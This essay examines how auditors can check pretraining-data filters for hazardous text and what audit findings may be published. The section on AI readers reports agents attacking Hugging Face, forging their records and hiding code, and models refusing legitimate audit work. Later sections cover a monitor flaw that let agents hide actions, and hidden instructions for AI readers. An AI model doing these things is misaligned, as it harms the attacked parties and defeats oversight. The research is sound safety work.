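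A much faster method is to have a second classifier rank the documents and read only the top of the list. One person could read the top 10,000 in about four weeks. This is a good way to find dangerous documents that the filter missed, but it cannot show that such misses are rare, because the second classifier may miss the same kinds of page. It also exposes the reader to far more dangerous material. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, someone reading the random sample would see about three dangerous documents in two and a half years. If one in ten of the top-ranked documents is dangerous, someone reading those would see 1,000 in a month. The ranking itself is also hazardous, because it is a rough list of the filter's misses.

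Two separate searches can give an estimate of how much both overlooked, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first search finds 60 missed pages, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's pages, so it probably found about half of all the missed pages, which puts the total at about 100. Together the searches found 80 different pages, leaving about 20 that both overlooked. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same kinds of page, as two classifiers trained on similar examples would.

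### Matching fingerprints

Most American institutions cannot legally view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to verify it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Stanford researchers nevertheless audited the training dataset LAION-5B for it in 2023. The dataset consisted of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, and developers had used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods of finding CSAM without looking at the images.

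The dataset came with a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe, and Thiel's team started with the highest scores. It sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint records roughly what a picture looks like, so it still matches after the image is resized. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images, then checked the matches and removed the false ones. The team used the confirmed images to search the dataset for others with similar content, which gave it hundreds of thousands of new links to send to PhotoDNA. It also ran a classifier meant to recognise abuse images that were not already known.

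404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected images and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Thiel said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so a model trained earlier could have learned from images that nobody could check any more. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

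LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the next year. According to LAION (2024), the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. These were exact fingerprints, so they would miss a resized copy. LAION compared them with fingerprints that it already had for its own images and removed 2,236 links without opening any. It calls this figure a strict upper bound on links to material known to its partners, and argues that it refutes much higher estimates. Its own breakdown gives reason for doubt:

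- the 16.2 million fingerprints from the two organisations matched at most 1,129 + 18 = 1,147 links
- at least 2,236 − 1,147 = 1,089 links, nearly half, therefore matched only Thiel's much shorter list

Checking against a very large list of known items missed about half of the suspected images already found in the dataset. Thiel's team had presumably found those images with its more flexible methods. Nobody knows how many more went undetected.

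Text is harder to match than images. Changing the date at the bottom of a web page changes the page's exact fingerprint. Fingerprinting every run of about ten words avoids this problem and also finds partial copies, but a paraphrase or translation may not share any run with the original. There is also no equivalent of the Canadian Centre that keeps a large shared list of known weapons text for developers to match against. Someone would have to compile that list, and it would be at least as sensitive as an auditor's list of misses.

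An auditor could copy one technique from the clean-up. Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that deleting links from a public dataset leaves a record of which links were deleted, and that record is a directory of illegal images. LAION removed about 65 million links, most of them merely suspicious, so the 2,236 make up about 1 in 29,000 of the deletions. An auditor could likewise hide a filter's misses among many harmless pages when telling the developer what to remove. This would slow attackers down more than stop them, because a keyword search of the deleted pages would recover many of the dangerous ones.

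### Matching against a secret list

Ordinary fingerprints do not keep a list secret from someone with a copy of the web. Cryptographers have a solution, which biologists already use to screen DNA orders. Companies that make DNA want to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen without revealing the customer's designs, and the people who maintain the list of dangerous sequences do not want to publish it.

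*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which uses fingerprints that depend on a secret key. Several servers each hold a share of the key, and none holds all of it. Slightly simplified, the standard method works like this:

- The DNA company converts a piece of the order into a number, h, and disguises it by raising it to a random power, r, which it keeps to itself.
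- Each server raises the disguised number to its own share of the key. Multiplying the answers together gives h^(rk), where k is the whole key.
- The company removes r, which leaves h^k, the keyed fingerprint.
- A separate database server compares this with the keyed fingerprints of the dangerous sequences.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result. This keeps the order hidden from the key servers and the key hidden from the company. The protocol is designed to reveal only the number of matching pieces to the company and the database.

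A government agency could use the same method to check a training corpus against a list of known dangerous pages. The developer would learn only the number of matches, so no cleared expert would have to confirm that any particular page was accurate. But the agency would have to limit how many queries the developer could make. If there were one match among 375 million documents, roughly the number that *Deep Ignorance* kept from its main stage, the developer could identify it in 29 queries by repeatedly testing half of the remaining documents.

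SecureDNA also assumes that the company submitting the order is honest. In a similar audit of training data, a developer could get a clean result by leaving out the pages that would be flagged. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) also found structural weaknesses in the protocol that could let altered database answers go undetected. That would be a serious flaw in an audit, because the developer has a strong interest in the search finding no matches.

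Exact matching works better for DNA than for text, because nobody could list every way of rewording a paragraph. Biologists can predict many of the altered versions of a short DNA sequence that would still function, and add them in advance to the list of sequences to match.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors have a harder version of this problem. They need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a country gets credit for dismantling it, but they aren't allowed to learn how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. However, the host country may suspect that the device records its secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green.

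In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test for verifying a warhead without ever recording its secret design. The test fires neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. Before the test, the host secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300, so that both should finish at 1,000. A fake produces uneven totals, but a genuine warhead produces the same total at every detector, apart from random noise, so the inspector learns nothing about its design.

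The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. A host who has doctored one set escapes detection half the time. The chance of escaping ten rounds in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

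Random selection carries over well to training data, but comparison with a genuine warhead does not, because nobody has a corpus known to be clean. A developer with, say, 100,000 files could commit to its corpus by giving the auditor a fingerprint of each file before learning which ones will be tested. If the developer has tampered with 1% of the files, a random sample of 300 will include at least one tampered file about 95% of the time. The auditor would still need some way to recognise tampering, such as comparing the files with an independent copy of the web.

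A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a purely digital mathematical method, to prove that an agreed program had searched the committed files and flagged nothing, without showing the auditor any of them. Such proofs take far more computing than the search itself, so a word list is a more realistic candidate than a large classifier. The proof would also be only as informative as the program, since a search with a poor word list could miss hazardous material and still flag nothing.

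### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a cheaper way to run a program on data that the parties will not show each other. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a description of the software inside. Before sending any data, each party checks this description against the program it approved. The enclave runs the program, releases the result only to the agreed recipients, and then shuts down.

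*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of secret material, the participants used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

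Five rows are very little evidence of how the method would handle 375 million documents. But people approve a program once, however much data it will process, so the long approval is less discouraging than it looks. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's own slowdown at less than 5%.

A second pilot, in August 2026, used real secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the organisation Brundage works for, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and Google could not see the questions.

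Both pilots tested a model, but the same arrangement could test a corpus. The developer would supply the documents, and the auditor or a government agency would supply a secret classifier. The enclave could then send the list of misses to the developer, who needs it, and only the number to the auditor, so that the auditor could not leak the list.

This arrangement has several weaknesses. A program could leak text in its results, either deliberately or because it is badly written, so someone competent has to read the code before approving it. Trask and colleagues warn that when many processors work together, the timing of their messages may leak information, and researchers have breached earlier generations of enclave. Everyone must also trust the company that made the hardware and whoever checks its signatures. As with the other methods, the developer decides which files go in, and the number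 of misses doesn't show whether the classifier was any good.

### Planted test documents

An auditor can test a filter without reading anything dangerous by writing harmless documents that the filter should remove, such as articles that use the vocabulary of a dangerous procedure but have invented or useless content. The auditor mixes these into the raw data before filtering and counts how many remain afterwards. If the filter removes all of 300 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches more than 99% of documents like them.

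To estimate the number of real misses, the auditor also needs to know how many dangerous documents the filter removed. Suppose it catches 95% of the planted documents, and experts who sample the removed set estimate that it contains 1,900 dangerous ones:

- the original data contained about 1,900 / 0.95 = 2,000 dangerous documents
- the filter missed about 2,000 − 1,900 = 100

Testing a filter with planted documents works only if real documents are as easy to catch as the planted ones, and Anthropic's experience with invented documents makes that doubtful. Planting harmless but real scientific papers would help, as would translating them or rewriting them in the style of forum posts. Even then, a good result is mainly evidence about the kinds of document the auditor thought of.

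The developer must not be able to recognise the planted documents, or it could remove them by hand. The auditor should therefore mark them in a way the developer can't detect, for example by keeping a private list of their fingerprints or putting an odd but natural phrase in each one. The auditor also has to add the documents before filtering. If training is already over, the auditor can only ask the developer to run the filter again on a fresh mixture, and trust that it is the same filter.

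Planted phrases can also help show that the developer trained the model on the corpus it presented. The auditor puts made-up phrases into documents the filter should keep, and later checks whether the model assigns the planted phrases a higher probability than similar phrases that never appeared anywhere. One copy of a phrase may leave no measurable trace in a large model, so the auditor would have to plant many copies. A positive result shows that the developer trained the model on those documents, but doesn't rule out training on others.

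### AI models as readers

An auditor can also have an AI model read the material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how this works in practice. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises finding out what the agents had done and why.

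The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check the results but found both the evidence and the analysis hard to follow, so they often had to accept the analysis without confirming it.

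METR reports several mistakes by the AI agents it used as readers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. An early search for deception missed that agents had forged parts of their own records, while a later search aimed at tampering found at least 96 cases. The investigators could not rule out that the readers had lied to them, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used as a reader, had also taken part in the attack.

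The readers did better on narrow questions with checkable answers. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random and asked who had written them, the readers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the readers.

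Reading a web page is an easier job than following a conspiracy among hundreds of agents. Pages are short, and a reader can judge most of them separately. The scale is also manageable. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document and a price of $1 per million tokens, reading everything that *Deep Ignorance* kept from its main stage would require:

- 375 million documents × 1,000 tokens = 375 billion tokens
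- 375 billion / 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR, ≈ 16 hours
- 375,000 million tokens × $1 per million = $375,000, a little less than METR's investigation used

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models look for misbehaviour in agents' logs that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the cases where an agent hid its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching every case. With hazardous documents, people would have to help even with the estimate. If 1 document in 100,000 is a miss, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 5,000 false alarms per miss.

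### Will a model read hazardous text, and who sees its logs?

Many models refuse to read this kind of material. In its own investigation of the attack, Hugging Face first sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hall and Thompson had to leave out Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 because both refused to label the logs. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without the cyber safeguards.

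Models are more likely to refuse to rate the pages that matter most, so an auditor should count every refusal as a flag and have a person look at the page. Failures without a refusal are worse because they are harder to notice. A model may give a vague or low rating to avoid discussing a dangerous topic, and a web page may contain hidden instructions telling AI readers to call it harmless. Auditors can use planted documents to detect the first problem and, to some extent, the second.

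An AI model trained on well-filtered data may also fail to recognise a dangerous page, because judging such pages well probably requires the knowledge that the filter was supposed to keep out. The best AI reader may therefore be a model trained on unfiltered data, with its safeguards removed, and the auditor would have to guard that model as carefully as the documents.

The logs of the model that does the reading need protection too. In METR's searches, the model picked out the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. In a filter audit, the same kind of output would be a ranked list of dangerous pages with notes on why they are dangerous. If the auditor uses a commercial service, the provider receives the pages and may keep them, and its staff may review anything its safety systems flag. If the auditor uses the developer's own model, the developer may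 be able to see every question.

Using an open-weight model on an offline machine in the supervised room avoids both problems, though the model may read the material somewhat less well. Hugging Face found that this also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords in it, from leaving the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI models summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For a filter audit, the summary could be as short as one number per topic, and the notes could be erased once people have checked the flagged pages.

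### What each method can support

| Method | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | Misses are rarer than a stated rate | Whether any remain |
| People read what a second classifier ranks highest | The filter missed at least this many documents | How many more it missed |
| Exact fingerprints | Particular known texts are absent | Paraphrases, translations and unknown texts |
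| Private matching | The same, without revealing the list | Whether the developer submitted everything |
| Zero-knowledge proof or secure enclave | An agreed program gave this result on these files | Whether the program recognises hazards, and whether the model trained on these files |
| Planted documents | The filter catches this share of documents like the planted ones | Whether real hazards resemble them |
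| AI readers | An estimate of how common misses are, once people check the flags | Individual misses, and any blind spot the readers share |

None of these methods can support a claim that a corpus contains no hazardous text. The claim that misses are rare is within reach, and combining methods makes it much cheaper to test. Suppose an AI model reads a random sample, people read only what it flags, and planted documents show that it catches 80% of hazards with a 5% false-alarm rate:

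- to make up for the hazards it overlooks, the sample must grow to 300,000 / 0.8 = 375,000 documents
- the model flags about 5% × 375,000 ≈ 19,000 of them
- at a minute each, people need about 310 hours instead of 5,000

Two people could do that reading in a month, and almost everything they read would be harmless. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model catches 80% of hazards. If it catches only 40%, because the planted documents were too easy to spot, the same clean sample shows only that misses are rarer than 1 in 50,000. An auditor should spend some of the time saved on making the planted documents harder to catch.

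## Who decides what an audit may say in public?

An audit reassures the public only if somebody publishes a finding, and developers who let outsiders in have usually kept a say in what those outsiders publish. They have a good reason, because attackers can learn what to ask the model about from a report that describes a filter's weak spot. But the same passage may also embarrass the developer, as the sentence "the word list contained no chemistry terms" would. When a company removes such a passage, outsiders can't easily tell which of the two worries led it to do so.

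### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had this argument in 2011, after two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

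The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work, a request it had never made before.

The board could only advise. The journals held the papers back voluntarily, and *Science* made its cooperation depend on a government plan to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. Nobody produced a workable plan, which would have required someone to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified. Export rules were another obstacle, because the omitted details would not count as published, and sending them abroad might then require a licence.

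In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because the participants saw no practical way to share the details selectively. The advisory board met again in late March, where it read revised manuscripts and heard non-public information about the risks and benefits. It then reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified by then that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died, which early press coverage had not conveyed. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the agenda to get the result they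 wanted.

The Dutch government also had a veto, because it treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology that required a licence. Fouchier first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the board's request. Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether a licence had been needed.

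Supporters of openness concluded that redaction does not work in science, because other researchers need the details to check and use a result. People more worried about security concluded that the review had come too late. Fouchier had presented the results at a conference in Malta three months before the board's request, and reviewers and editors had already read the manuscripts. The US government acted on the second conclusion. In the same week as the March meeting, it issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review research of this kind that they funded or conducted, and a 2014 policy required research institutions to conduct their own reviews. The dispute also made the two technical papers famous.

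Redaction should work better for an audit than it did for the flu papers. Few people need to see the documents a filter missed in order to use the finding, and the developer, which can fix the filter, already has them. But other auditors need a way to check the work. The bird flu case also shows the risk of negotiating publication terms after the results exist, when each side knows what it stands to lose.

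### What METR could publish

METR, which has worked inside several AI companies, has agreed on terms in advance. The reviews described here show how different terms work in practice, though none of them examined a pretraining filter.

The earliest arrangement was the most restrictive. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could fine-tune its open-weight model for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR (2025) reports that its conclusions did not change but that OpenAI asked it to remove one substantive passage. The passage compared the published version of OpenAI's paper with an early draft, which OpenAI regards as confidential. It concerned METR's request for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. Of six urgent recommendations, this was the only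 one that METR judged OpenAI had not fully met. The comparison seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. OpenAI had also limited the review in advance to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and narrowing a review's scope leaves a company less to redact later.

In the summer of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including the company's internal code, the monitor's instructions and interviews with about a dozen staff. The two evaluators wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public version appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended.

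OpenAI decided what to cut from that version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the company redacted the exploit steps and other details of a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. The evaluators could still disclose that the flaw existed and publish some unflattering numbers. They estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and that for over two months the monitor had skipped about a tenth of the eligible traffic from the company's coding agents.

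A filter audit should divide its results in roughly this way, publishing the size of the gap and keeping the way through it private. The weak point is that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, and they have not checked. Readers therefore have only the company's word that the problem these independent evaluators found is gone.

METR's terms with Anthropic that autumn gave the company broader power to redact, but also made clearer METR's right to report the redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could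 help other AI developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to remove facts did not extend to that judgement.

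METR also puts a short redaction statement at the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. It used almost the same sentence for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Including the statement every time is sensible because readers will notice if it is missing.

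Readers of a redaction statement must still trust METR's judgement of what mattered. In November the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In a letter to the committee, White (2026) called the missing information commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy by 11 December. He argued that the reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

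Byrne's argument is stronger, at least for commercial secrets, because a parliamentary committee does not compete with AI developers. Confidentially disclosing a list of hazardous pages would be riskier, because every additional reader could leak it and few members of parliament could judge its contents. An auditor could make such disputes easier to resolve by labelling each redaction as commercial or hazardous. A committee could then ask for the commercial passages and leave the hazardous ones to a specialist.

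### The October 2026 dismissals

An agreement between a company and an auditor may leave it unclear what individual employees can tell the auditor. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of sensitive information, and the press had covered the case by 2 October 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some of the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

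OpenAI publicly explained the dismissals a week later. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company called their conduct a breach of trust but did not specify what they had shared.

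The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason, without elaborating, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

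Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the communications. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can do an assigned job in good faith and still break a rule about how to do it. Whichever account is right, the dispute may make other employees less willing to talk to an auditor. An engineer who knows that a filter skipped half the chemistry pages may decide that mentioning it isn't worth the risk. An audit agreement could specify which employees may speak to the auditor, what they may share and through which channel, and it could bar the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits. This would also protect the developer, because a leak outside the agreed channel would be easier to identify.

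### Weaknesses in encryption

In the cryptography case of late 2026, the government wanted secrecy at least as much as the companies did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the case to private conversations that began that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

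The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *The New York Times* had reported the NSA's request in early December, including a proposal to limit further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to the headline of *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), the agency was also considering tighter restrictions. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

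On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. The NSA had already issued a public warning and guidelines for moving to the newer encryption.

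The public thus learned that a problem exists, roughly how urgent it is and what to do about it, without learning how to exploit it. Even so, the news that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them is an idea hazard, because rival code-breakers can infer that the search is worth funding. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser nevertheless argued, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this argument, since two competing companies made such discoveries independently. Secrecy in such a case gives defenders more time to prepare, but this helps only if they know they need to.

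Millions of organisations have to replace their own encryption, so somebody had to warn them. But if an auditor finds that a filter missed something and the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer needs to act, and publishing the details would help almost nobody else. Open-weight models are more difficult because the companies that host them could add their own screening if they knew where the gap was, but a warning that reached all of them would also reach attackers.

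### Who holds the veto

Under METR's arrangements, the developer could stop METR from publishing particular facts but not its conclusions. Such terms depend on the company's continued goodwill. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

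The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets the developer decide what to publish, but it requires that a regulator see the full text. Under its safety chapter, a developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. If the public needs a summary to assess or reduce serious risks, the developer publishes one and may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must respect confidentiality, but it can compare the two versions, so a company that removes an embarrassing passage by calling it hazardous risks being caught. These rules cover the developer's own documents, and an audit report would need a similar rule.

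Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of the audit report. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full one. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This principle is sound, though factual corrections and influence can be hard to separate. For example, when a developer corrects a finding that a page is hazardous, it also lowers the number of hazardous pages the filter is reported to have missed. The contract must also state who decides when the auditor and the company disagree about a redaction. Even the full version should leave out the addresses of the pages the filter missed, because directors don't need them to tell whether management fixed the filter.

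A neutral arbiter could decide those disagreements. The bird flu board had some of the necessary independence, but it lacked binding power and a plan for sharing the information it wanted withheld. The proposed Pathogen Data Board, with its deadlines and appeals, is a better model. The rule for missed deadlines may matter as much as the panel's membership. Keeping a disputed passage secret until the arbiter decides lets the developer benefit from delay, but publishing it automatically could release something dangerous. After a missed deadline, overall conclusions could be published by default, while anything that would help a reader find a hazardous page stays secret.

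Software security has a simpler version of this rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline stops companies from using secrecy to avoid repairs. It suits a hosted model, whose developer can add protection within weeks, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the gap will still be there after the deadline.

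Classification review lets the government veto what an auditor publishes. There may be no alternative for nuclear findings, but a cleared auditor may have to submit even harmless writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he had published without the agency's approval, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. Officials may also have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet, for example if it shows that their classified benchmark failed to detect a dangerous model. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and kept this scrutiny largely out of sight. Outsiders cannot tell whether it used that power well.

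| Arrangement | Who holds the veto | What limits misuse of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approval of the auditor's text | The developer | The auditor may be able to disclose the cuts | An embarrassing fact can go the same way as a hazardous one |
| Company redaction, as in METR's terms with Anthropic | The developer, over non-public facts only | The auditor reports whether its findings depended on the cuts | Others cannot check the evidence |
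| EU Code summaries | The developer | The AI Office can compare them with the full documents | The public relies on the regulator to object |
| Full and public versions of an audit report | Whoever the contract names | Directors, and sometimes regulators, read the full version | More people hold sensitive material |
| Neutral arbiter | The arbiter, subject to appeal | Deadlines and written reasons | Few people are both expert and independent |
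| Classification review | The government | Appeals within government, and the courts | Officials may be protecting themselves |

### What a public finding on a filter could contain

A useful finding need not quote or locate any hazardous text. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the size of the corpus, which matches the *Deep Ignorance* one:

- Scope: the auditor examined the 375 million documents that the developer identified as the model's pretraining text, looking for material useful in biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It did not examine data from later training.
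- Method: people read a random sample of 300,000 documents. Two specialists separately judged each document that a reader flagged, and a third decided when they disagreed, which happened in 12% of cases.
- Error bound: the specialists confirmed three misses. With 95% confidence, misses are rarer than 1 in 38,000 documents, provided that the readers recognised what they saw.
- Reservations: no cleared specialist judged the nuclear documents. The developer removed two passages from the report, one as hazardous and one as commercially sensitive, and neither affects the conclusion. The finding lapses if the developer changes the filter or adds data.

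The error bound comes from asking how common misses could be without making a count as low as three surprising:

- if the sample contained 7.75 misses on average, the chance of finding three or fewer would be about 5%
- 7.75 / 300,000 ≈ 1 in 38,700
- across 375 million documents, that allows for up to about 9,700 misses
- the best single estimate is 3 / 300,000 × 375 million = 3,750

The finding should include the last two figures, because a rate of 1 in 38,000 sounds reassuring on its own and a developer might prefer to publish only that. Readers should also know that the corpus probably contains several thousand such documents. Removing the three the specialists found would hardly change that estimate.

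The example gives no separate results for chemistry or biology, because attackers could use a ranking to find where the filter is weakest. The public still gets an upper limit for each subject, since if all misses together are rarer than 1 in 38,000, chemical misses alone are too. But a mildly useful page and a very dangerous one count the same, so the auditor and the developer should agree before the work starts on how dangerous a document must be to count.

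An unfavourable finding needs more care, because publishing that a filter failed invites people to probe the model before the developer has repaired it. A short delay with a fixed end is therefore reasonable, but if the developer has not yet released the model, it can hold back the release instead. The parties should announce the publication date at the start, so that people notice if the report does not appear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is a step in this direction, since it set out what Transluce planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. Waiting will not repair an open-weight model that is already in circulation, so the auditor should publish at least the overall verdict, without saying which subjects the filter missed. People need that verdict to decide whether to host the model.
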